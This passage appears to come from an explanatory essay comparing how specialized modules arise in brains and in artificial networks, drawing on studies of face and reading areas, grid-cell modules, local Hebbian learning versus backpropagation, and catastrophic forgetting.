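Regions that respond to faces are a harder case because they seem like something evolution would specify. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on three monkeys raised from birth by people wearing masks, so that the monkeys never saw a face. The monkeys had normal maps of the visual field and developed regions for other categories, but none for faces. Evidence from blind people seems to conflict with this. In 2020, Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people blind from birth while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects, and found an area that responded more to the faces in roughly the same place as in sighted people.

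The two results are compatible if the area needs experience of faces but can get it through touch, and if something other than vision determines the area's location. Ratan Murty's group suggested that its long-range connections do. Other visual areas change more in blindness. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that parts of the visual cortex of people born blind respond to the meaning and grammar of sentences, much as the usual language areas do. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a review of such findings, describes a constrained plasticity, in which experience changes what circuits do but each circuit keeps its own biases. Some of this evidence suggests that early visual areas differ more between blind and sighted people than higher areas do.

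Reading provides a cleaner test because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a dedicated area. Yet literate people have an area that responds to written words, in roughly the same place. In 2016, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scans of children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight, when they could read and the area had developed. Each child's brain connections at five predicted where the area would appear, while the tissue's responses at five did not. This is a correlation, since the study did not alter the children's connections, but the ferret experiments, which did reroute connections, give a reason to interpret it causally.

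Most of these findings fit a constraint on placement, meaning where in the cortex a function develops. The scaffold gives each patch of cortex a set of connections that suits it to some jobs better than others, and experience determines whether it takes on those jobs. That would explain why the layout of the brain is so similar across people, but not why reading needs a dedicated area at all.

### Modules from smooth gradients

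The gradients in the cortex change smoothly, but the borders between modules can be sharp. Grid cells, for example, form modules along a strip of cortex, and cells in the same module share a spacing between the locations where they fire. The spacing jumps from one module to the next, although properties of the cells, such as the strength of their synapses, change gradually along the strip.

Biologists have had two main explanations for such structures. Lewis Wolpert suggested that cells sense the concentration of a chemical and switch on different genes above different thresholds, which requires genetic machinery for each border. Alan Turing showed that local competition can generate regular patterns, like an animal's spots, without a plan, but these patterns usually have only one scale. According to *Turing pattern design principles and their robustness*, many phenomena in development are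 best explained by the two processes working together. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) combined them in a mechanism they call peak selection, described in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*.

Khona and colleagues simulated a strip of neurons that compete with their neighbors. Competition produces evenly spaced bumps of activity, and the spacing depends on how far each neuron's influence reaches. When the reach increased smoothly along the strip, so did the spacing, and no modules formed. When they added a second, slightly wider interaction with the same reach everywhere, the strip divided into a few modules, each with its own constant spacing.

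This happens because the fixed interaction favors some spacings and suppresses those in between. In the simplest case, it favors patterns that repeat a whole number of times within its width. If the width is 120 neurons, the favored spacings are 60, 40, 30 and so on, for two, three and four repeats. The graded interaction has a single broad preference that slides smoothly along the strip. At each place, the network settles on roughly the favored number of repeats closest to that preference:

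| Place along the strip | Repeats per 120 neurons that the gradient prefers | Spacing the gradient alone would give | Repeats the network settles on | Actual spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 57 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 50 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 44 | 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 36 | 3 | 40 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 33 | 4 | 30 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 31 | 4 | 30 |

Since the spacings are a fixed width divided by whole numbers, the theory predicts their ratios. If $\lambda_m$ is the spacing of the module with $m$ repeats, then

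$$\frac{\lambda_m}{\lambda_{m+1}} = \frac{m+1+\phi/2\pi}{m+\phi/2\pi}$$

where $\phi$ is a number that depends only on the shape of the fixed interaction. With $\phi = 0$, successive ratios are 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4. In one animal with four recorded modules, the spacings were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm, which gives ratios of 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25. The match is impressive, though Khona and colleagues chose the value of $\phi$ that fitted best and compared only three ratios in this animal. Averaged over all values of $\phi$ and four modules, the prediction is 1.37, against about 1.42 observed across animals.

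Peak selection needs very little genetic information. The number of modules depends on the smallest and largest reach of the graded interaction, not on the length of the strip. In simulations with 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 neurons, the number of modules and their spacings stayed the same while the modules grew. Genes could add a module by changing one end of the gradient. The MIT News article *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* quotes Khona's prediction that no gene or cell property has to change abruptly where the grid scale does.

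The modules in the simulation also work independently. When the researchers silenced a whole module for 50 milliseconds, its neighbors were unaffected and it recovered almost immediately. Yet the connections are as continuous across a border as inside a module. A network can therefore have independent parts even when its wiring doesn't divide into dense groups and its modularity score $Q$ is low. These modules are not specialized for different jobs, however, because they all track position, each at a different scale.

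Other models produce grid modules from a smooth gradient too. *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells* (Urdapilleta, Si and Treves, 2017) uses a gradual change in a time constant. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* (Kang and Balasubramanian, 2019) uses inhibition whose reach gradually increases, together with excitatory connections along the strip. The existence of modules therefore can't show which mechanism the brain uses. Recordings from young animals suggest that grid organization doesn't come from experience. The activity of grid cells repeats in two directions, so its possible states form a surface like that of a doughnut, and *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports that this structure exists before the animals navigate.

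All of these models need neurons with positions, a property that varies from one end to the other, and interactions that are strongest between neighbors. A transformer layer has none of these features, so peak selection can't create modules there.

### Category regions without a blueprint

Peak selection doesn't involve learning. In 2022, Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut modeled regions that depend on learning, the patches in people's higher visual areas that respond to faces, objects or scenes. They arranged units on simulated sheets of cortex, penalized connections according to their length and made each unit either excitatory or inhibitory, as most neurons are. They then trained the network to recognize faces, objects and scenes, without assigning any unit a category in advance.

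Clusters that preferred each kind of image appeared anyway, and each was especially involved in representing its own kind. Blauch's group concluded that general constraints on connections and the need to perform well in several domains could explain such regions without a blueprint for faces. The finding from the monkeys that never saw faces fits this explanation, since a network can't form a face cluster without faces in its training data. This model and other networks with a spatial layout, including those in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, show that learning could produce these regions, not that it does so in a real brain.

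### Fixed entry points and brain geometry

A fixed entry point for each sense may matter as much as the layout of the tissue. The 2026 study *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* separated these factors by training three kinds of recurrent network on a memory task. Each network had 100 units representing 100 regions of the brain's left hemisphere. It saw a target, then three test items in sequence, and had to respond only to the one that matched. The first kind had no anatomical constraints. The second received input only through 14 units representing visual regions and had to answer through 27 units representing a network of association regions. The third had the same entry and exit points, plus a pressure to match connection strengths to real distances between regions.

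| | No constraint | Fixed entry and exit | Fixed entry and exit, plus brain geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (chance is 33%) | 92.0% | 74.3% | 75.9% |
| Training epochs until performance settled | 4,019 | 21,150 | 11,729 |
| Prediction of activity in human brain scans | No better than chance | No better than chance | Well above chance |

Fixed entry and exit points made the task harder to learn, and adding the geometry nearly halved the training time. Some brain-like connection patterns, such as local clustering, also appeared in the networks with only fixed entry and exit points, but faded once those networks had learned the task. The study used one task and measured connections and the match to brain scans, so it doesn't show whether fixed entry points make different units responsible for different abilities.

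### Built-in divisions in artificial networks

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested entry points and specialization together. Their networks had two modules of 25 recurrent neurons. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit, and the correct answer depended on the digits and on whether both were odd or even. In principle, each module could identify its own digit and pass a single bit to the other. The researchers varied the proportion $p$ of the 625 possible connections between the modules that were present. For two equal modules that are fully connected inside, the modularity score is

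$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which can't exceed 0.5. With 69 connections between the modules, $p$ is 0.11 and $Q$ is about 0.40. With only six, $p$ is about 0.01 and $Q$ is 0.49.

They measured specialization by training a separate small network to identify each digit from one module's activity, disabling each module in turn, and comparing the modules' responses when one digit stayed the same. All three measures showed only weak specialization even at $Q$ above 0.4 and rose sharply as $Q$ approached its maximum. So a network's wiring can look very modular while both modules work on both digits.

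Specialization also depended on the inputs. If the two digits were often the same, the modules didn't specialize, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. Giving the modules different kinds of input, such as digits and letters, strengthened specialization. When both modules saw both images, specialization was much weaker and depended on module size, appearing when the modules were too small for either to identify both digits. A genetic scaffold that sends vision and hearing to separate places provides the conditions that produced the strongest specialization here.

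All text enters a transformer through the same input, whatever its subject, and every part of a layer can read all of it. This corresponds to the shared input in Béna and Goodman's experiment. Models that also accept images often process them first in a separate component, but its output usually joins the same stream as the text. It is less clear whether a transformer's resources are tight, because large models have many neurons but also have far more to represent than the two digits in that experiment.

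Other artificial networks have specialized without separate inputs. In 2021, Chelsea Voss, Chris Olah and colleagues described this as branch specialization in the online journal *Distill*. Branches are parallel groups of neurons that, for some of a network's layers, connect mainly within their own group. Their earliest example was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that its designers had split in two because it didn't fit in the memory of one graphics chip. The two halves of the first layer had the same design and received the same image, but one learned mostly black-and-white edges and the other mostly colors. This happened in every training run, although either half could be the one that learned colors.

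A later image network called InceptionV1 had branches of different sizes. In one of its layers, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contained all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white regions from colored ones. Voss and colleagues calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was below one in 100 million. That branch's filters also covered a larger area of the image than those of most other branches, which may have suited it to detecting this difference. But filter size can't explain the specialization in AlexNet, where the two halves had the same design.

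AlexNet shows that branches can specialize without being assigned roles, while Béna and Goodman's modules usually shared the work. One possible reason is that the two studies looked at different things. Edges and colors are features that serve many abilities, so a network could have a color branch and still have no part that developers could remove to eliminate one ability. Attention heads are the closest thing to branches in a standard transformer, since each layer has many parallel heads with the same design. Training may well give them different roles, but the architecture doesn't determine which head gets which role or whether the roles correspond to abilities.

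Designers can also assign the roles themselves. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, started from ordinary trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every layer and named them after brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. As in a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to one of the copies. The copies began identical, and training made them different in three stages:

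1. The researchers trained the copies on 3,055 worked examples. Another AI model had labeled each sentence with one of the four roles, and only the matching copy processed that sentence's tokens in full.
2. They froze the copies and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole system on 939,000 general examples without role labels.

There were only about 0.3% as many labeled examples as general ones, yet the division largely survived the last stage. Removing the logic copy caused a large drop on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social copy slightly improved the scores. The separation was incomplete, since removing the language copy hurt performance on every benchmark and some reasoning tasks relied on several copies. The researchers also searched for specialized units with tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. The test for logic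 identified the right copy, but the test for social reasoning was less successful, perhaps because it contained only ten pairs of examples.

The models performed as well as or better than comparable models whose copies had no assigned roles. This is evidence that a transformer can have removable parts without a large loss of ability, at least at this scale. It is weak evidence for Ngo's inference, which is about parts that develop without anyone assigning them. The experiment is closer to what genes do, because a small early bias determined each part's job and later experience developed it.

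### Uniform layers and random starting weights

An ordinary transformer has no such bias. Each layer has the same design, and the neurons within a layer differ before training only in their random starting weights. Those differences break the permutation symmetry between neurons, but they don't favor mathematics over poetry. If training produces a group of neurons for mathematics, the group can appear anywhere the computation allows, and training again from other random weights could put it somewhere else. Neuroscientists can look for the language areas in roughly the same place in a new patient, but AI researchers would have to search each new model from the beginning.

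A commenter on LessWrong who had studied the brain for years argued that brains are easier to understand than large neural networks because brain modules sit in the same places in everyone and can barely move. The comment appeared under *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a post that defends large networks against the charge that they are uniquely hard to understand. In the commenter's view, development fixes the brain's long-range wiring before birth, and learning then changes only local connections. The commenter compared a neuron to a house in San Diego with an axon that ends in one Manhattan neighborhood. The axon can switch to a building nearby but can't move to Washington. The commenter guessed that if surgeons could replace half of an infant's prefrontal cortex with extra visual cortex, the remaining prefrontal cortex would end up perhaps 2% larger than it otherwise would have been, and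 the child would be terrible at planning.

Someone else had suggested that more intelligent animals have more undifferentiated, rewirable cortex, which the commenter thought was exaggerated. Another participant questioned the link between fixed wiring and fixed function. Artificial networks also have fixed wiring and learn only by changing connection strengths, yet the same network can learn almost anything.

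The ferret experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. After surgeons rerouted axons at birth, the ferrets' auditory cortex learned to process images, so the tissue was more flexible than the commenter's example implies. But this required surgery, because an axon that ends in the auditory cortex can't deliver its signal to the visual cortex, however much the animal learns. In a transformer, each MLP neuron has an adjustable weight for every number in the residual stream, so it can learn to use any information that earlier layers have written there. Its fixed wiring therefore excludes almost nothing, and further training can move a function in a way that learning in an adult brain cannot.

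## Local learning rules and backpropagation

A synapse can change only in response to signals that reach it. Neuroscientists call a learning rule *local* when the change depends on the activity of the two neurons the synapse joins, sometimes together with a chemical such as dopamine that spreads to many synapses at once. Donald Hebb proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1949. If neuron $i$ has activity $x_i$ and sends signals to neuron $j$, whose activity is $y_j$, the strength of the connection changes by

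$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, x_i \, y_j$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The main problem with this rule, according to *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024), is that connections can only grow. Firing rates are never negative, so the product isn't either.

Competition between neurons solves this. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, use a rule based on earlier work by Erkki Oja:

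$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, y_j \left( x_i - \sum_k y_k w_{ik} \right)$$

The sum runs over all the neurons that receive signals from neuron $i$. Suppose $x_i$ and $y_j$ are both 1, $w_{ij}$ is 0.7, and the only other receiving neuron has activity 0.5. If the connection to that neuron has strength 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and $w_{ij}$ grows by $0.1\eta$. If it has strength 0.8, the sum is 1.1 and $w_{ij}$ shrinks by $0.1\eta$. The sending neuron could compute this sum in its cell body and pass it to all its synapses.

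Many synapses also respond to the order of spikes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. This works over tens of milliseconds, but a reward may arrive seconds later. Three-factor rules handle this delay by having each synapse keep a fading record of recent spike pairs, called an eligibility trace. A broadcast signal such as dopamine then turns the trace into a lasting change. If the trace has a time constant of one second, 37% of it remains when a reward arrives one second later.

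### The backpropagation update

In a network with one hidden layer, backpropagation changes the connection from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, x_i \, f'(a_j) \sum_k v_{jk} \, e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the error at output $k$, $v_{jk}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to that output, and $f'(a_j)$ measures how much the unit's activity responds to a small change in its input. The Hebbian rule multiplies $x_i$ by the receiving unit's activity, whereas backpropagation multiplies it by the sum of the output errors, each weighted by the unit's influence on that output.

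A real synapse has no obvious way to obtain this sum. It would need information about the strengths of the synapses on the far side of the receiving neuron and the errors beyond them, but axons normally carry spikes in one direction. In a recurrent network, it would also need a record of past activity. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, write that neither requirement has a known biological counterpart. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, say there is no strong evidence that brains use any form of gradient descent, although theorists have proposed several ways they might.

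### How correlated activity forms groups

A local rule can divide a network into groups without any instruction to do so. For example, suppose four units start with a connection of strength 0.5 between every pair. A sound activates units 1 and 2, a picture activates units 3 and 4, and the two alternate. Each time, the connection between the two active units grows by 0.1, and each active unit then scales its incoming connections so that they again total 1.5.

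After the first sound, the connection between units 1 and 2 grows to 0.6, and scaling reduces it to 0.56. Scaling also reduces the connections that unit 1 receives from units 3 and 4, from 0.5 to 0.47. Over many rounds of one sound and one picture, these small changes add up:

| Rounds | Connections within each pair | Connections between pairs | Modularity $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
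| 10 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1.46 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The groups form because of the timing of the stimuli. If the sound and the picture always occurred together, all four units would be active at once, every connection would grow by the same amount, and scaling would return them all to 0.5. In a brain, anything that sends different signals to different places, such as the fixed routes from the eyes and ears, makes such groups easier to form.

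In *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks*, Bergoin, Torcini and colleagues (2024) simulated the process with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory spiking neurons. For 35 seconds, they presented two stimuli in random order, each driving its own half of the network at about 50 spikes per second. The excitatory connections within each half strengthened, and those between the halves weakened. They then removed the stimuli and let the neurons fire by themselves for 20 seconds, with the learning rule still active.

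The network's behavior after training depended on how its inhibitory neurons learned. When all of them followed an anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens connections between neurons that fire together, one half silenced the other. When all followed a Hebbian rule, the halves became independent. A mixture produced stable modules that could still inhibit each other, and brief spontaneous bursts of activity within a module helped maintain its connections. Stimuli that targeted overlapping groups also produced hub neurons with mixed selectivity. So the local rule could create modules, but the experimenters had chosen which neurons received which stimulus.

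### What backpropagation favors

Backpropagation can change any weight to reduce the error at any output. Suppose a hidden unit has a connection of strength 0.5 to an output used for adding and one of strength 0.4 to an output used for comparing. If their errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the sum in the update is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.14$, so one correction combines the errors from both tasks. If a unit has so far helped only with adding, but its activity could also reduce the comparing output's error, the connection between them grows, even if the unit is never active at the same time as the other units used for comparing. The update doesn't favor connections within a group of units over connections between groups.

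The same is true of dedicated and mixed units in a linear network, where each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. If we rotate the hidden layer's starting weights, as in the earlier example with $x$ and $y$, the whole training run is rotated in the same way, and the network makes the same errors throughout. Gradient descent therefore does not favor dedicated units.

Nonlinear units break this symmetry. For a ReLU unit, $f'(a_j)$ is zero whenever the unit is silent, so inputs that leave it silent don't change its incoming weights. A unit that responds to arithmetic at the start will learn mostly from arithmetic. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, found that multilayer perceptrons, networks built from layers like the MLP layers in a transformer, developed specialized neurons when the data fell into clusters. A substantial fraction of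 these neurons were active mostly on inputs from one cluster. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) describes a network trained by ordinary gradient descent on two interleaved tasks. The network used different populations of hidden units for each task. Specialization therefore doesn't require a local rule, at least in small networks with suitable data.

### Comparisons of learning rules

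Almost no studies have changed only the learning rule and tested the effect on modularity. Researchers have trained the same network with local and gradient-based rules, but they have usually measured performance, the resources the learned representations use, or how closely those representations resemble brain activity.

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest comparison. One of its simpler tasks has eight objects, each with a position and three two-valued features: size, shape and color. The network must output a series of turns, which depends only on the features, and a memorized routine unique to each object. The paper's equations imply that a fully connected linear network takes eight-ninths of the turn signal from the features and one-ninth from the position. The features alone would be enough to work out the turns, and using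 only them would help the network with objects it hadn't seen.

Jarvis and colleagues then replaced gradient descent with four other rules, including one they call Hebbian and one that resembles predictive coding. The networks learned at different speeds but ended up with the same mapping from inputs to outputs, including the same mixture of features and position. The mixture disappeared only when the researchers built separate modules for the two kinds of input and output. However, all four rules add a term to the gradient descent update, so none is local in the sense above. The mapping also doesn't show how the hidden units divided the computation.

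Inoue and colleagues compared a strictly local Hebbian rule with backpropagation on three audiovisual datasets, using the same architecture and limit on connections. They measured how much information about the input a network retained for a given amount of information about the task. The Hebbian networks retained less than sparse networks trained by backpropagation, and were slightly less accurate on some datasets. But a shallow backpropagation network restricted to nonnegative values retained about as little, so some of the Hebbian advantage may come from nonnegativity rather than the local rule.

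Another study, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), compared an image-recognition network with human brain scans after training it by backpropagation and by three rules that are more brain-like. When evaluated at high resolution, a network with random weights resembled the primary visual cortex more than the one trained by backpropagation did. Resemblance to that area is therefore weak evidence of what a learning rule contributes.

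Ramavarapu and colleagues tested whether a local rule is enough to keep modules separate. Their spiking networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, using a three-factor rule driven by reward. The researchers assigned neurons to modules in advance, one module for each action, with a few connections between modules. In the example they show, the modules were less distinct with reward learning alone than with an added term that weakens connections leaving a module. The added term also raised the average score over training by 65 to 87 points across three neuron models.

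Even the clearly separated modules didn't all produce useful output. Each network had two extra modules with no assigned action, and cutting their outgoing connections barely changed the score in two of the three neuron models trained with the added term. Removing these modules entirely did lower the score, because they had been absorbing signals that would otherwise have gone to the action modules. The experiment shows that a local learning rule doesn't guarantee well-separated modules, but it had no backpropagation condition, so it can't show whether local rules or backpropagation produce more modularity.

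### Local rules that approximate gradients

Whittington and Dorrell guess that learning rules matter little to the algorithm a brain ends up with. They accept that local learning makes exact backpropagation implausible, but different learning methods can arrive at the same solution, and several local rules come close to following the gradient.

One approach replaces the outgoing weights $v_{jk}$ in the backpropagation update with fixed random numbers, so that updating a synapse no longer requires the strengths of other synapses. In *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014), networks learned this way, including one with 1,000 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. In predictive coding, extra neurons signal the difference between a layer's activity and a prediction of it, and each synapse is updated using nearby error signals. Millidge and colleagues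 proved that predictive coding approximates backpropagation in any network, according to the survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024). If two rules follow nearly the same gradient from the same starting weights, they should reach similar solutions and similar degrees of specialization.

Ordinary gradient descent can also look Hebbian. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction $\gamma$ at each step. Near the end of training, the learning signal must on average balance this shrinkage, so it equals $\gamma W$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights. Its overlap with the average Hebbian update is then

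$$\gamma \, \langle W, \mathbb{E}[y x^{\top}] \rangle = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y \rVert^2\right] > 0$$

since $y = Wx$. Koplow and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small networks, including a small transformer. In one image classifier, the similarity between the two updates was 0.93 with strong weight decay and 0.05 without it, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

Hebbian changes in real synapses are therefore weaker evidence against gradient-like learning than they seem. Despite the resemblance, the two rules aren't interchangeable. When Koplow and colleagues trained the same classifier with Oja's rule, it performed poorly, and the rule's updates didn't align with those of gradient descent.

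### One objective or many

Locality is a separate matter from how many training signals a network receives. Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, provide a useful comparison. They trained a network of 512 spiking neurons to imitate an expert program that keeps a humanoid robot walking, and changed only how the recurrent connections learned:

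| Training of the recurrent connections | Feedback | Survival rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.7% |
| Reward-modulated spike timing | One signal for the whole network | About 11% |
| Eligibility propagation (e-prop) | A separate signal for each neuron | 100% |
| Backpropagation through time | Exact gradient | 100% |

E-prop and the method with one broadcast signal both use local eligibility traces. E-prop matched backpropagation, while the broadcast method did worse than leaving the connections unchanged. For this task at least, how detailed the feedback is seems to matter more than whether the rule is local. Atwi and colleagues compared performance but didn't report whether the networks differed in modularity.

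In an essay in Asterisk magazine, Adam Marblestone argues that evolution probably built many specific objectives that train different parts of the cortex. He draws on Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety and who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem sends the learning subsystem perhaps hundreds or thousands of different training signals. On this view, two patches of cortex could start with much the same structure and specialize because they receive different signals.

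Some of the evidence comes from flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of a learning center called the mushroom body. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of the bird's tutor. A 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Marblestone acknowledges that scientists are far from validating the details. The fly and songbird findings show that specialized training signals exist, but not that they divide the human cortex into language and reasoning areas. The rewired ferrets are a reason for caution, since whatever training signals their auditory cortex received didn't stop it from learning to process images.

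Language models are also trained on more than one objective. Pretraining uses a single loss, although the text covers many subjects. Developers then often use reinforcement learning with many rewards, such as those for correct mathematics, working code or answers people prefer. But a reward for working code can change any weight in the model, including those that help it write poetry.

Suppose raising a weight would improve objective 1 at a rate of 0.3, and lowering it would improve objective 2 at a rate of 0.5. If only objective 1 trains that part of the network, the weight rises by $0.3\eta$. If both objectives train the whole network, it falls by $0.2\eta$, and performance on objective 1 gets worse. Adding more rewards therefore doesn't reproduce the arrangement Marblestone describes, in which each signal trains a particular region.

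Designers can send training signals to particular parts of a transformer. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, let each labeled sentence train only the matching copy of a layer, and the resulting division largely survived later training without labels. Ordinary transformers are trained without such assignments, so any specialized parts they develop must come from the data, the activation function or some other feature of training.

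## Lifelong experience in sequence and shuffled training

People learn most things one after another. A child can learn to swim over the summer, spend the autumn on fractions and still be able to swim the next year. If a network used the same weights for both skills, the changes that helped with fractions could ruin its ability to swim. Separate parts would prevent this, so learning in sequence is a possible reason for the brain to have them. That reason might not apply to a transformer, because its training data is shuffled.

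### When learning one task damages another

Let $L_A$ be the loss on task A, and let $g_A$ be its gradient, which lists how much $L_A$ would change if each weight changed slightly. Let $g_B$ be the same list for task B. One step of gradient descent on task B changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$. If the step is small, the loss on task A changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_A \approx g_A \cdot (-\eta \, g_B) = -\eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

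To calculate the dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$, we multiply the two entries for each weight and add the products. The table shows examples for a network with two weights and $\eta = 0.01$.

| $g_A$ | $g_B$ | Dot product | Change in the loss on task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | None |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | Falls by 0.03 |
| (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | Rises by 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | None |

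With gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 3), the tasks use separate weights, so learning one has no effect on the other. The dot product is also zero for (1, 1) and (1, −1), where both tasks use both weights and the effects cancel. Task A can therefore be protected even when the tasks share weights.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses the sign of the dot product between two examples' gradients to define transfer, where learning one example improves performance on the other, and interference, where it makes performance worse. Sharing more weights increases the potential for both. A network that divides its weights between tasks avoids interference between them but also loses transfer.

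### Why order matters

Suppose task A requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and task B requires $w_1 = 2$. The loss on each task is half the squared error, and both weights start at 0. The weights (2, 0) solve both tasks.

If the network trains on task A alone, both weights rise equally until they reach (1, 1), which solves the task. Training on task B alone then raises $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so the weights end at (2, 1). Their sum is now 3, and the loss on task A, which had fallen from 2 to 0, rises to 0.5.

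The first step on task B does almost no harm, because the gradient of task A is zero at its solution. But by the time $w_1$ has reached 1.5, the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) for task A and (−0.5, 0) for task B. Their dot product is −0.25, so more training on task B makes the network worse at task A, and nothing in the loss on task B corrects for this. Shuffled training would instead step against the sum of the gradients, (0, 0.5), which lowers $w_2$ and leaves $w_1$ unchanged. This helps with task A. Shuffled training continues to (2, 0), where both losses are zero.

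The order of training wouldn't matter if task A depended only on $w_2$, since training on task B never changes that weight. Separate parts are therefore more useful to a network that learns tasks in sequence than to one trained on shuffled data. They can still be useful under shuffled training when no single setting of the shared weights solves both tasks. For example, if task A needed $w_1 = 1$ and task B needed $w_1 = 2$, mixed training would settle at 1.5 and fail at both. Such conflicts could also encourage specialization in language models.

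### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how much a network can forget when it is trained on one task after another. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They trained a network by backpropagation on the 17 sums that involve adding 1, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding 2. After one to five rounds of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the old sums right.

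People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then slowly lost those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot abruptly.

French traces the problem to a single set of shared weights, which is also what lets these networks generalize. Early remedies mostly reduced the overlap between the hidden units that different patterns used. One method made the most active hidden units slightly more active and the others less active, which reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns. Networks with such sparse codes often generalized worse.

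A network can also retain learning that its answers don't show. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found that in some cases more of the learning is lost.

Brains can also suffer catastrophic interference. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 seconds again. They adapted no faster to the last change than to the first, as if they had completely lost the original interval. Rats that had learned both intervals in mixed trials could later switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people also showed the effect under some conditions and seemed immune under others. Rats and people both have specialized brain regions, so having such regions doesn't guarantee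 that old learning will survive.

### Evolved networks that forget less

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tested whether modules help with this problem in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting* (2015). They simulated animals that had to learn which foods were safe. Each summer had four foods, two nutritious and two poisonous, and each winter had four different ones. A season lasted five days, and a life lasted three years. An animal that remembered the previous summer could eat correctly from the first day of the next. The researchers chose the poisonous foods at random for each lifetime, so animals couldn't evolve to know in advance which foods were safe.

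Each animal's brain was a small network whose wiring evolved over 20,000 generations. During the animal's life, the connections changed by a Hebbian rule, and modulatory neurons could turn learning up or down in particular parts of the network. The researchers ran evolution 100 times with selection for performance alone and 100 times with an added preference for fewer connections. An animal that ate all the nutritious food and no poison scored 1, and one that ate everything or nothing scored 0.5.

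| Median result | Selection for performance alone | Selection for performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Performance | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Performance when each new season erased all learning | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Performance without modulatory neurons | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The preference for fewer connections made the networks more modular and much better at the task. This advantage disappeared when the researchers erased the animals' memories at the end of each season, which suggests that it came from better memory. The networks that evolved for performance alone did better with their memories erased, so what they had learned in one season must have hindered them in the next.

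This is good evidence that modular networks can forget less, but weaker evidence that sequential experience produces modules. Animals in both conditions lived through the same alternating seasons, yet after 20,000 generations the networks selected for performance alone were less modular than those whose connections were also limited, so the difference came from that limit. Ellefsen and colleagues also could not rule out that having fewer connections reduced forgetting directly, with modularity as a side effect.

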